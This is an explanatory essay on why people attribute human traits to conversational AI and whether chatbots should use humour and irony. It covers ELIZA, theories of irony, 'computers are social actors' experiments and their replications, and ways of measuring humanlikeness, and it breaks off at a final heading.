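# Anthropomorphism in conversational AI, and whether humour and irony should be designed in

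## What anthropomorphism, humour, irony and sarcasm are

Anthropomorphism is attributing human feelings, mental states or character to something that is not human. People do it to cars and storms, and they do it readily to software that holds a conversation. Designers of such software have to decide how far to encourage this, including whether the software should joke. They disagree because joking can make an exchange more pleasant and a correction easier to accept, but may also lead users to believe the software has an understanding or affection that it lacks, and so to trust it more. Users may make this mistake because, until recently, people heard spontaneous jokes only from other people. Experiments do not all agree on how often either effect occurs.

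### Anthropomorphism and software that talks

Anthropomorphism is a user's attribution of human qualities to something nonhuman. Anthropomorphic design is the maker's choice of features that invite this attribution, such as a name, a voice or jokes. Either can occur without the other. A driver may curse at an engine for being stubborn although nobody designed it to seem human, and customers may ignore the first name and chatty manner a company gives its booking system. Whether the system has a mind is a separate question. Users who attribute feelings to a chatbot could be right or wrong, but their belief doesn't determine whether it has them. Experiments in this field mostly measure users' perceptions, either perceived humanlikeness (how human an agent seems to a user) or social presence (the feeling of being in contact with another social being).

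The classic case is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1967. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated the kind of psychotherapist who repeats a patient's words as questions. The program scanned each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and used a rule for that keyword to split the sentence and fit the pieces into a stock reply. Given "You are very helpful", it kept the last two words and printed "What makes you think I am very helpful?" When it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. Weizenbaum chose therapy because the program could then work without any knowledge of the world.

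Users confided in ELIZA anyway. By Weizenbaum's account, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The episode disturbed him enough that he wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which argues against the idea that computers could stand in for human judgement. The tendency to read far more understanding into a program's output than the program warrants is now called the ELIZA effect, and it can persist in people who know how the program works. Part of the explanation may be what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means explaining and predicting behaviour by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions.

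It is less clear how many of ELIZA's users were really under an illusion, since the evidence is largely anecdotal. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, a scholar of computational media, has argued that long sessions usually turned into play, with users either goading the program into nonsense or helping it stay coherent. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam thought that the secretary had needed an outlet for her feelings and that her father had mistaken this need for stupidity. Either way, ELIZA's plain questions were enough to start users attributing human qualities to it without any jokes, though humour may add to the effect in other agents.

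ELIZA was an early conversational agent, software that holds a dialogue in text or speech. Most such agents now run on a large language model, which works quite differently. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), and training adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. The trained model can continue text in almost any voice found in its training material, including a comedian's. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it responds more like a helpful assistant. Finally, whoever deploys the model can put written instructions before the conversation to give it a name, a tone and perhaps a sense of humour. A solemn agent and a wisecracking one may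 therefore be the same model with different instructions, so humour is easy to add or remove.

### Humour as incongruity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*, the dominant theory of humour in philosophy and psychology is the incongruity theory, which holds that people laugh when they perceive something that breaks their mental patterns or expectations. Stand-up comedians use this principle when they divide a joke into a set-up, which creates an expectation, and a punch line, which violates it. Two older theories are the superiority theory, on which laughter comes from feeling superior to somebody else, and the relief theory, on which it releases pent-up nervous energy. Hardly anyone now defends the relief theory. Against the superiority theory, the encyclopedia cites an experiment in which Lambert Deckers had people lift a row of weights that looked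 identical. The first several were identical, but the next was much heavier or lighter, and most people laughed when they lifted it, apparently without comparing themselves with anyone.

Incongruity alone is a loose criterion for humour, because a misprint is also incongruous. Many theorists therefore add that the hearer must be able to make sense of the odd element. In *What's So Funny About That?*, Kieran Setiya says philosophers tend to converge on the exhibition or resolution of incongruity. He traces the idea to Francis Hutcheson, who in 1725 attributed laughter to images that clash but have some resemblance.

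A pun shows both the incongruity and its resolution. In *Does Not Compute*, Veale, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, imagines someone pleased with a Covid booster who calls the vaccination campaign "a jab well done". "Jab" is incongruous because the hearer expects "job". But the two words sound almost alike, and "jab" is also an ordinary word for an injection, so the hearer can recover the stock phrase and see why the speaker changed it. Without the vaccine context, the same words would look like a typo. One of Veale's own jokes failed this way. He wrote to a friend that he and his wife, baffled by a time-travel film, planned "to see it again last week". Gmail underlined "last" as a probable error, detecting the incongruity without connecting it to the film.

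### Three accounts of one ironic remark

Verbal irony is saying something one does not mean literally, so that the hearer recognises an attitude towards it. Suppose Anna and Ben go for a walk because the forecast was for sun. An hour later a storm hits, and Anna says, "Lovely weather." Ben understands her at once, and philosophers and linguists have given three main accounts of how he does so.

The philosopher Paul Grice began from the assumption that conversation is cooperative. Hearers expect speakers to keep to certain maxims, one of which is not to say what they believe to be false. A speaker may break a maxim quietly, as liars do, or may flout it, which means breaking it so blatantly that the hearer is bound to notice. On this account Ben could reason as follows:

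1. What Anna said is plainly false.
2. She knows that it is false, and she knows that I can see that too.
3. So she cannot be trying to fool me.
4. Unless the remark is pointless, she must mean something else that is obviously related to it.
5. The most obviously related thing is the opposite: the weather is awful.

Ben need not go through these steps consciously, but Grice held that it must be possible to reconstruct them. Their conclusion is the weak point, because it has Anna indirectly telling Ben that the weather is awful when he is soaked and already knows it. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, raise the same difficulty with a diner who calls a disappointing dish succulent in front of someone who has just eaten it. Not every ironic remark has an opposite, either. Popa-Wyatt (2014), in *Pretence and Echo*, discusses a passenger who asks an absurdly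 cautious driver who always keeps the tank full whether they should stop for petrol. The passenger is mocking the driver, but it is hard to say what the opposite of a question would be.

Grice himself saw that reversing the literal meaning was not enough to make a remark ironic. In an example that Popa-Wyatt retells, a man passes a car with a shattered window and remarks that all its windows are intact. His companion is baffled. The remark is obviously false and its opposite is easy to infer, but nobody would take it as ironic. Grice concluded that irony must also express a hostile or derogatory judgement, or a feeling such as contempt. The two later theories start from that attitude and disagree about how the words convey it.

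Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, proposed that the ironist echoes a thought. The title refers to a distinction from logic. A person who says that Paris is large uses the word "Paris", while a person who says that "Paris" has five letters only mentions it. On their view, Anna says "lovely weather" to echo an earlier thought, here the forecaster's (or the two walkers' own that morning), and to show what she thinks of it, rather than to describe the sky. Ben has to work out that Anna does not hold the thought now, whose it was, and that she finds it ridiculous. He doesn't need to infer anything new about the rain.

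This account explains an asymmetry that Grice's does not. "Lovely weather" works as irony in almost any storm because people generally hope for good weather, so the speaker always has a hope to echo. "Terrible weather", said under a blue sky, doesn't work unless somebody had predicted rain. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) tested the theory with a reading exercise in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*. Readers were more likely to find an out-of-place remark ironic when something earlier in the story gave the speaker a statement to echo. In one story, a woman who has found her way says "We are definitely lost!", and the remark is more likely to seem ironic if someone has said earlier that they were getting lost. The finding is evidence against simple reversal of meaning, which requires no earlier statement. It is weaker evidence against the third account, because the ironic speaker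 could be imitating the earlier one.

*On the pretense theory of irony* (Clark and Gerrig, 1984) gives that third account. In this account, Anna is pretending to be someone with poor judgment who makes the remark sincerely to an audience that doesn't know better. Ben is meant to see through the pretense and recognize what she thinks of such a speaker and of anyone who would agree. The theory fits the way irony spreads through a conversation. If Ben answers, "Yes, I'm so glad we came," it is natural to describe him as joining in the pretense.

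Dan Sperber objected with the example of Bill, who likes to call himself patient and then loses his temper. When Judy says, "Bill is such a patient person," she cannot be pretending to be Bill, because Bill would not talk about himself that way. The philosopher Gregory Currie answered that she need only pretend to have a point of view from which Bill looks patient. This brings the two theories close together, and Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some people regard them as indistinguishable, though her title presents them as alternatives. Popa-Wyatt combines them, arguing that the speaker pretends to hold one view, perhaps an exaggerated one, and thereby echoes another that somebody holds or might hold.

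### What irony asks of the hearer

For machines, the differences between these accounts matter less than what they share. On all three, Ben has to represent a mental state of Anna's that is itself about a thought or mental state: her knowledge of what he knows, her scorn for the forecaster's belief, or her view of an imaginary fool. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states theory of mind, and they call it second-order when it involves one person's thought about another's thought. Spotorno, Cheylus and colleagues (2013), in *What's behind a P600?*, report from their earlier brain-imaging work that an ironic sentence activates the theory-of-mind network more than the same sentence does when it is literally true. Some earlier imaging studies had given mixed results. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous cite a study of five-, seven- and nine-year-olds in which success on a second-order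 belief task was strongly associated with understanding irony, even after the researchers controlled for age, memory and vocabulary.

It is still unclear why understanding irony is linked to theory of mind. Metaphors are often literally false too, but understanding them does not show the same link. *Grice on Irony and Metaphor* defends the view that irony, unlike metaphor, requires two separate applications of second-order theory of mind. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous think that mind-reading is only part of the explanation, and that the hearer must also believe the speaker has checked a claim and found it false or irrelevant. Ben, for example, must assume that Anna has compared the forecast with the sky.

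This is roughly why people treat irony as a sign of a mind. In humans, it seems to draw on the ability to think about other people's thoughts. But the evidence concerns human hearers, so it does not show that anything that produces an ironic sentence must have reasoned the same way. For example, a program could print "Lovely weather" whenever a rain sensor was wet.

### Error, lies, sarcasm and satire

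The same two words can be a mistake or a lie, depending on what the speaker believes and wants.

| "Lovely weather" as | Situation | Does the speaker believe it? | Does the speaker want the hearer to believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Anna has not looked outside since the morning | Yes | Yes |
| Lie | Anna wants a guest to go home, and the curtains are drawn | No | Yes |
| Irony | Anna and Ben are both standing in the rain | No | No |
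| Sarcasm | They are standing in the rain, and Ben had promised her sun | No | No, but she wants him to feel the criticism |

Children seem to learn these distinctions in order. According to Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, young children first take an ironic remark for an error, then for a lie, and only later for irony. One study found that nine-year-olds still tended to take irony for lying, and that children did not reliably tell irony from deception until about thirteen. Adults find this easier partly because they use what they know about the speaker. In an experiment by Albert Katz and Penny Pexman, people found a statement more sarcastic when it came from a comedian than when it came from someone such as an English professor. This is a problem for chatbots, because users may have no settled idea of what kind of speaker a chatbot is.

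Sarcasm is irony with a target, usually meant to criticise or mock. Writers use the word inconsistently. The philosopher Kendall Walton equated irony with sarcasm, and Popa-Wyatt leaves the difference aside, so studies of "sarcasm" and studies of "irony" often cover much the same remarks. Satire is a work or performance that attacks people or institutions through ridicule, often with irony throughout, as in Jonathan Swift's proposal that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. Humour overlaps with all of these but is not the same as any of them, since Anna's remark need not be funny and the pun about the jab is not ironic.

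### Four styles of joking

Psychologists also classify humour by what people use it for. The best-known scheme comes from the Humor Styles Questionnaire, which Rod Martin and colleagues published in 2003. It distinguishes four styles by whether a person's joking mainly serves the self or relations with others, and whether it is benign or harmful. An assistant could attempt any of the four after making a mistake, such as booking someone onto the wrong train.

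- Affiliative humour amuses other people and puts them at ease: "At least we'll both know Crewe station after this."
- Self-enhancing humour keeps up an amused outlook when things go badly: "One more station to cross off the list."
- Aggressive humour teases or ridicules others, and much sarcasm belongs here: "Some people read the ticket before they pay."
- Self-defeating humour wins approval by making the joker the butt: "I couldn't find a train in a railway museum."

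The questionnaire was designed to study how people's self-reported habits relate to their well-being. Only part of that applies to software. A designer can copy the wording of each style, and users may well react differently to being teased and to being put at ease. But for people, self-enhancing humour is partly a private way of coping, and printing the line about crossing off a station doesn't show that a program has anything to cope with.

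### Detection and production

Recognising jokes and irony is a different ability from producing them, but Veale uses puns to show how closely the two can be related. A program can detect the pun on "jab" by checking that the wording is improbable, that a similar-sounding phrase is far more probable, and that "jab" fits the surrounding talk of vaccines. To produce a pun, it can reverse the procedure, starting with a familiar phrase and swapping in a similar-sounding word that is unlikely in that phrase but suits the topic. He argues that irony works by the same basic mechanism, except that what the speaker says and what the hearer infers are linked by meaning and knowledge of the world rather than by sound.

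Veale finds the strongest practical case for detecting irony, because irony can make a complaint look like praise. Even a support system that isn't meant to be funny needs to recognise that "Great, third outage this week" is a complaint. It doesn't need to produce irony, since it can fix the outage without joking. Veale argues for producing it because a witty remark can soften implied criticism, for example when software advises somebody against sending an angry email.

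## Why people see human traits in software that talks

Users confided in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own words into questions. This kind of behaviour has three main explanations. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo list the conditions under which people attribute minds to things. According to the "computers are social actors" theory, people follow social habits with computers without needing to believe anything about the machines. In Dennett's account of the intentional stance, attributing a mind to something is a practical way to predict its behaviour. All three explanations are older than software that jokes well, so any predictions drawn from them about a joking agent are inferences.

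### Knowledge, prediction and company

In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo use three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise at some times and not at others: how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, how much someone wants to explain and predict the thing's behaviour, and how much they want company.

People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they reason from that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar. The knowledge comes to mind more easily when the thing resembles a person. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 review of research on robots, a human shape, a voice, gestures and even apparent membership of the user's own group can all have this effect. A joke should have it too, because people associate jokes with other people. But the effect may fade for someone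 who has swapped jokes with chatbots for years, because she also knows about chatbots and a joke may remind her of them instead.

There is better evidence that people anthropomorphise things because they need to predict them. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) starts from a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. All but one viewer described it as a human drama. Heider thought viewers made sense of the chaotic movements by giving the shapes motives. In later research, people who controlled the magnet that moved some marbles rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while people without control did so more often. Waytz and his colleagues also found that people attributed more mind to their computers the more often the computers malfunctioned. In three further studies, people attributed more mental states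 to unpredictable gadgets and robots than to predictable ones. In another, participants who were paid to predict a robot's behaviour anthropomorphised it more.

An agent that jokes unexpectedly should therefore seem to have more of a mind than one whose replies are routine, at least until users learn to expect the jokes. The jokes may not need to be good. If a faulty computer seems to have more of a mind than a working one, a baffling joke might have as much effect as a clever one, though it would make the agent less pleasant to use. A joke that the hearer understands also leaves less to explain, because she has resolved the incongruity. But she usually explains it partly by assuming that the speaker meant it, which already attributes an intention to the speaker.

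The desire for company should make lonely people more likely to find it in a machine. Affiliative humour, the kind that puts people at ease, should therefore affect them most.

### Politeness to a computer

"Computers are social actors" came out of experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues in the 1990s. The best known, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers in the way they are to each other. People who ask how they themselves did usually get a kinder answer than a third party would, and the experiment tested whether the same was true of a computer.

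In a tutoring session, the computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. It then gave a 12-question test, showed every student a score of eight correct answers, and displayed praise for its own teaching. The students then rated the sessions on a list of adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", some on the same computer, some on an identical one in another room, and some with pencil and paper. The program had no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" rather than "I".

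Students who answered on the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who answered in the other room. The same-computer ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies because they assumed honest opinions differ more. From this line of research, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded in *The Media Equation* that everyone treats media like real life and that "thinking will not make it go away". They argued that only living creatures behaved socially for almost all of human history, so people evolved quick, automatic responses to social behaviour and had no reason to develop separate ones for machines.

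Researchers call this response mindless because the user applies a social rule without first deciding that the computer deserves it. Reeves and Nass thought anthropomorphism, by contrast, was a conscious belief that took effort to sustain. Nass and Moon, reviewing these experiments in 2000, likewise argued that anthropomorphism could not explain the results. Another possible explanation was that users were being polite to whoever had written the program. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* by giving everyone the same interaction but telling some people they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The results suggested that people respond to the computer itself.

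If the theory is right, users should laugh along with a joking agent and judge its weaker jokes leniently, even if they would call it just a program when asked. Questionnaires about how human the agent seems might therefore miss much of the effect. Researchers could test this with the 1994 design by having users hear the same jokes from one agent and then rate them through either that agent or a different one. Under the theory, ratings should be higher when users give them through the agent that told the jokes.

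However, a later study did not reproduce the original result. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts but leaving out the pencil-and-paper group. People gave an average score of 5.7 whether they answered on the same computer or the other one, and the spread of answers was nearly identical.

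Heyselaar thinks novelty explains the difference. The students of the early 1990s used computers daily, but mainly for email and word processing, so a machine that taught them and praised itself was strange. She points to other experiments that found social responses to new technology, including a voice-operated navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, and to experiments that found none with a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021. This grouping seems a little convenient, because it counts robots as novel in 2016 and familiar five years later. The 1994 experiment also had only ten students in each group, so its large difference may have been partly luck, and a failed replication doesn't show whether luck or lost novelty is the reason. Heyselaar also cautions that people in 2022 may have assumed that the two computers shared data and so been polite on both, and that she tested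 only politeness, not the other social habits that Nass's group studied.

Defenders of the theory reply that a desktop computer is a poor stand-in for a chatbot. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, published in August 2026, argues that chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues. This is an expectation rather than a result, and the paper allows that the response could fade. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, provides some direct evidence. Chatbots that wrote in a conversational, human tone still produced more social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original experiment. In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) had already revised the theory to a form that could explain both findings. They proposed that people gradually learn habits specific to machines and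 use those instead of the ones they have for humans.

Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot repeatedly over three weeks and rated its intimacy, believability and likability lower with each conversation. The effect of humour could fade in the same way, and perhaps faster, since much of a joke's appeal is surprise.

Researchers also disagree about whether the source of a joke matters. Lew and Walther (2023) contrast the idea that people apply familiar scripts, in which case what an agent says matters most, with the idea that people react to violations of what they expected from a particular speaker. If scripts dominate, a good pun should work about equally well from a person or a program, but if expectations dominate, users who expect software to be dull may find the pun either delightful or unsettling. The speaker does seem to matter, at least for politeness. According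 to UC Santa Cruz's *Ph.D. candidate Elise Duffau co-authors article on voice assistant politeness*, people judged polite phrases differently depending on whether they believed a person or an artificial agent was using them.

### The intentional stance and irony

Dennett was less interested in what triggers attribution than in what it is good for. In a passage that Waytz quotes, he describes the intentional stance as a procedure:

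1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would further those aims if those beliefs were true.

Dennett contrasted the intentional stance, which predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, with predicting from physics and from what the thing was built to do. Someone playing a chess computer could in principle trace its circuits or read its code, but supposing that it wants to win and has noticed the undefended queen is far quicker. Doing so need not be foolish or habitual. Dennett even held that if the stance predicts something's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the thing really does have beliefs, in the only sense he thought the word had. Many philosophers reject that claim, but the stance can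 be useful even if they are right.

Irony gives people an unusually strong reason to adopt the intentional stance. If a storm grounds a flight and the airline's chatbot writes, "Lovely weather," a passenger who considers only that the chatbot was built to give accurate information will conclude that it has made an error. To take the remark as irony, she has to credit the chatbot with thoughts, such as scorn for the forecast, so getting the joke is almost the same as attributing beliefs. A pun demands less, because two words sound alike whether or not anybody intended it. The intentional stance therefore suggests that irony should invite more attribution than wordplay.

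But the passenger can reason this way without believing that the chatbot finds anything funny, much as chess players say that a program is "worried" about its king. She may even treat the chatbot as a fictional character, as Wardrip-Fruin suggests some of ELIZA's users did. Eng, Yam and Gray (2023) reject this reading for social robots, arguing that people treat a machine that moves and talks as a real social agent with a mind, rather than as a representation of one. A text chatbot doesn't move, so their argument may apply to it less strongly.

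It is also unclear how much the stance improves people's predictions. In a study that Waytz describes, people watched films of a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. They wrote about two of these in human terms and about the other two objectively. They felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms, but the study did not test whether they could. This matters for chatbots because a user who enjoys a chatbot's irony may wrongly feel that she understands how it works.

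### Which wording invites attribution

None of these theories covers particular words in much detail. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) partly fill this gap in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*. They gathered 395 pieces of chatbot output from 50 articles and posts in which someone described the system as humanlike or its behaviour as harmful. At least two researchers annotated each piece, and the team sorted the expressions into 19 types. They also offer five "lenses", which are broad categories of what a text can suggest about the system that produced it.

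| What the text suggests | Example from the collected output |
|---|---|
| Internal states | "They don't know what I really want to be" |
| A social position | "Thank you, friend" |
| A material existence | "I sit quietly for a while every day" |
| Autonomy | "I don't want to talk to you anymore" |
| Skill in communicating | "Let's try a different topic" |

DeVrio and colleagues place humour under deliberate language manipulation, along with slang, emojis and pauses such as "Hmm", because a choice of style suggests that somebody made it. Irony also seems to fit their "pretense and authenticity" type, which covers text suggesting a mismatch between what a system presents and what is going on inside it.

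A single joke can contain several types of expression. In the self-defeating line "I couldn't find a train in a railway museum", the assistant that booked the wrong train refers to itself as "I", assesses its own ability and hints at a body that could visit a museum. If users find the agent more human after that line than after a plain apology, those features, not the humour, may be the reason. A fair experiment would compare the joke with a serious reply that has the same self-reference and admission of failure.

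A chatbot's denial that it is human does not reliably stop people from seeing human traits in it. Saying "I'm just a language model!" also makes the chatbot appear to know what it is and where its limits lie. One Meta AI reply in the collection combined the disclaimer with laughter, opening with "Haha, I'm just an AI". But users sometimes reject humanlike claims. When a companion chatbot suggested brunch, its user asked how an AI could do that. Jokes that depend on having eaten, slept or commuted may prompt the same question.

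The taxonomy does not show how strongly any expression affects people. The researchers deliberately looked for anything that someone might take as human, and they studied only English-language cases that had already attracted attention. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, looked at more ordinary material, including 2,000 logged ChatGPT answers, half of them chosen at random. They identified 17 behaviours, none of which is humour as such. Their examples include "I apologize for the confusion" and "I'm ready to assist with". If such bland phrases count, even a humourless assistant produces many human cues, and adding jokes may change less than designers expect.

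### Two recent tests

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people treat a chatbot as a friend. In the study, 52 people in Singapore used a standard prompt to make ChatGPT friendly and chatted to it for at least five minutes each evening for five days. For another five days they kept a journal instead, and half of them journalled first. They filled in the same questionnaires after each period.

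| Rating | After chatting | After journalling | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy (0–100) | 67.8 | 51.6 | below 0.001 |
| Animacy, or how alive it seems (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.019 |
| Anthropomorphism (1–5) | 3.20 | 2.98 | 0.078 |

By the usual threshold of 0.05, the chats raised ratings of empathy and animacy but not of anthropomorphism. Ho and colleagues suggest that users may see chatbots as a separate kind of living thing, without regarding them as humanlike. These figures are weak support for that idea. The differences in animacy and anthropomorphism are nearly the same size, 0.28 and 0.22 points, but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The researchers' own Bayesian analysis rated the evidence on both as only anecdotal. They took no measurements before the experiment began, and 34 of the 86 people they recruited dropped out or were excluded. The result for empathy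 is much firmer. It suggests that a friendly manner can make people feel understood within a week, even if they do not come to see the chatbot as much more human. However, the experiment did not separate friendliness from humour.

The other test concerned how people write about AI. Critics often object that phrases such as "how they think" mislead the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) reported an experiment on this with 815 people in the United States. Most of them read several pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in an anthropomorphic or a plain version. Where the anthropomorphic version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", for example, the plain one mentioned "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants gave their views on matters such as who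 is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

The choice of wording made little difference. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Readers of the anthropomorphic version also didn't use noticeably more human terms when they described a chatbot conversation. Opinions could change in a single session, since 97 people who read articles about the dangers of AI became more negative about its impact on society and less confident in safety testing.

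This is some evidence against a simple version of the knowledge factor, in which any human vocabulary brings human traits to mind and changes what people think. But Hou and colleagues asked for opinions about AI, not ratings of how human a system seemed, and their participants read about the technology rather than talking to it. Reading a journalist's claim that a model "thinks" is quite different from being teased by a model. Hou and colleagues also note that small effects could build up over years of exposure.

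### Differences between users

Some people anthropomorphise more than others, whatever the object. *Who sees human?* (Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, 2010) treats this as a stable individual difference. A need to predict how things will behave seems to be part of the reason. In an experiment that Waytz describes, people watched videos of two dogs, one of which moved less predictably. Viewers with a strong general desire for control anthropomorphised both dogs more than other viewers did. A joking agent tested mainly on such people would probably seem more human to them than to the general public.

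Loneliness matters too, though perhaps not much. Among the adults surveyed for *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, lonelier people reported anthropomorphising more at present, with a correlation of 0.22, which leaves about 95 per cent of the variation unexplained. Loneliness had almost no correlation with how much people remembered anthropomorphising as children, as one would expect if a current lack of company prompts the habit. But the survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the anthropomorphising came first, and autistic traits had a slightly stronger correlation with present anthropomorphism, at 0.27.

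*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) covers 666 people in China who already had a relationship with an AI companion. Those who saw their companion as more human tended to depend on it more, and this link was partly related to how well the companion met their psychological needs. The link was stronger among lonelier users across the whole sample, but loneliness made no such difference on platforms built specifically for companions or fictional characters. The product, or the sort of person who chooses it, may therefore also matter. The data do not show what causes what.

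There is less research on culture. Waytz notes that young children in industrialised, urban cultures tend to reason about animals from what they know of humans until they learn more biology, which suggests that upbringing affects what people use as a model. Some of the best evidence on chatbots concerns language. For *When AI feels more human*, Armagan-Bogatekin (2026) interviewed 33 Turkish speakers after they had used ChatGPT in both Turkish and English. They commonly felt closer to it in Turkish but found it more intelligent and efficient in English. Those with weaker English described it as more human in Turkish. They also complained when it mishandled culturally specific expressions. Humour relies heavily on such expressions, so a joke may be most likely to make an agent seem either human or foreign when it is in the user's first language.

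## Measuring how human an agent seems

Researchers can test whether joking makes an agent seem more human by asking users to rate the agent on a questionnaire, or by hiding that it is a machine and seeing whether people mistake it for a person. The two methods can give opposite results for the same text, because a reader may find the text warm and sensible and still be sure that a machine wrote it.

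### Rating scales

The Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for research on robots, is one of the most widely used sets of scales. It covers anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Each scale consists of pairs of opposites, and the user marks a point from 1 to 5 between the two ends of each pair. The pairs for anthropomorphism are fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike, and moving rigidly/moving elegantly.

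The last of these makes little sense for a chatbot that only writes. The pair "artificial" and "lifelike" also appears under animacy, so the two scores overlap. Likeability has its own scale, which matters for humour because a joke may make an agent seem friendlier without making it seem more human. An experimenter who combines the scales into one score cannot tell the two effects apart.

Social presence scales measure how people experience the contact rather than how they see the agent. In a common version, people rate how far they agree that they felt human contact, sociability, warmth and sensitivity. A friendly joke should raise the score almost by definition, since warmth is part of what is measured. A handwritten letter would also score well, so a high score doesn't show that people think the agent is human.

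Other questionnaires measure what kind of mind people think the agent has. *A Minimal Turing Test* (McCoy and Ullman, 2018) summarises research in which people rated a robot, a baby, God and others on capacities such as feeling pain and having self-control. Two dimensions, agency and experience, accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. Agency covers thinking and doing, including planning, memory and communication. Experience covers feelings such as hunger, joy and embarrassment. People rated robots high on agency and low on experience. They were uneasy about the idea of a computer with experience, but not about one with agency.

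Humour could affect either dimension. Working out what will amuse somebody takes planning and communication, which are part of agency, while being amused is part of experience. If users think an agent's jokes are clever but that it finds nothing funny, only its agency score should rise.

### Appearance, capacity and personality

In *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) divide the humanlikeness of text-based agents into three dimensions. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for answers that rise and fall together, to group the questions that 373 people had answered.

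| Dimension | What its subscales measure |
|---|---|
| Appearance | A general impression of humanlikeness; specific humanlike features |
| Capacity | Feeling and desiring; communicating; choosing; thinking |
| Personality | Competence; warmth; morality |

Suppose a rail company's chatbot has no name or picture and makes a self-deprecating joke when apologising for booking the wrong train. It might score low on appearance and high on warmth. Its score for feeling and desiring might not change, because many users will assume that someone at the company chose the tone. The joke also draws attention to the mistake, so the competence score could fall while the warmth score rises, and an average for personality would hide both changes. Ischen, Wang and Smit recommend combining these indirect measures with direct questions about how human the agent is, because the two kinds capture different judgements.

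An agent can score high on good qualities without resembling people, who are often anxious or careless. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a study from November 2026 that used both methods on the same texts. Sophie Körner and colleagues asked 70 people and seven language models to describe their own personalities in German, including their interests, hopes and how they behave under stress. They questioned each model ten times, for a total of 140 texts. Ten people then rated the writers' personalities and guessed whether each writer was human.

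These raters gave the models higher scores than the people on every trait, especially emotional stability. Yet they correctly identified 83 per cent of the texts as human or AI. The reasons they gave were mostly the length of the AI texts and their stilted, technical or analytical language. The people had also written more about leisure, feelings and relationships. Six chatbots that did the same guessing task were right 67 per cent of the time, although the best two did about as well as the average human rater.

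The 83 per cent figure may overstate how easily people can spot a chatbot today. The models included older ones such as ChatGPT-3.5, and they were asked to describe themselves, not to pass as human.

### Turing's game and the sense of humour

Tests in which a machine tries to pass as human go back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

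Turing's paper lists a sense of humour among the things people said no machine would ever have or do, along with being kind, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. People rarely gave reasons for these claims, and Turing suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for narrow purposes. He replied separately to a few items on the list, such as making mistakes, but not to humour.

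Turing added that describing how a machine could have a sense of humour, for example, would not impress doubters, because their real objection was often that a machine is not conscious. Someone who learns that a program makes puns by swapping similar-sounding words may well decide that it has no sense of humour after all. The imitation game avoids this argument because the interrogator sees only the messages.

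Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling human from machine after five minutes. Researchers sometimes treat fooling 30 per cent of interrogators as his pass mark, but Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the figure comes from this separate prediction.

For a long time, asking for a joke was a good way to expose a program. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) reproduces an exchange from a 1991 contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on Turing's game. A judge complained about the weather and asked for a joke. The winning program, much like ELIZA, remarked on the weather and turned the judge's sentence back into a question.

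### One word to prove it

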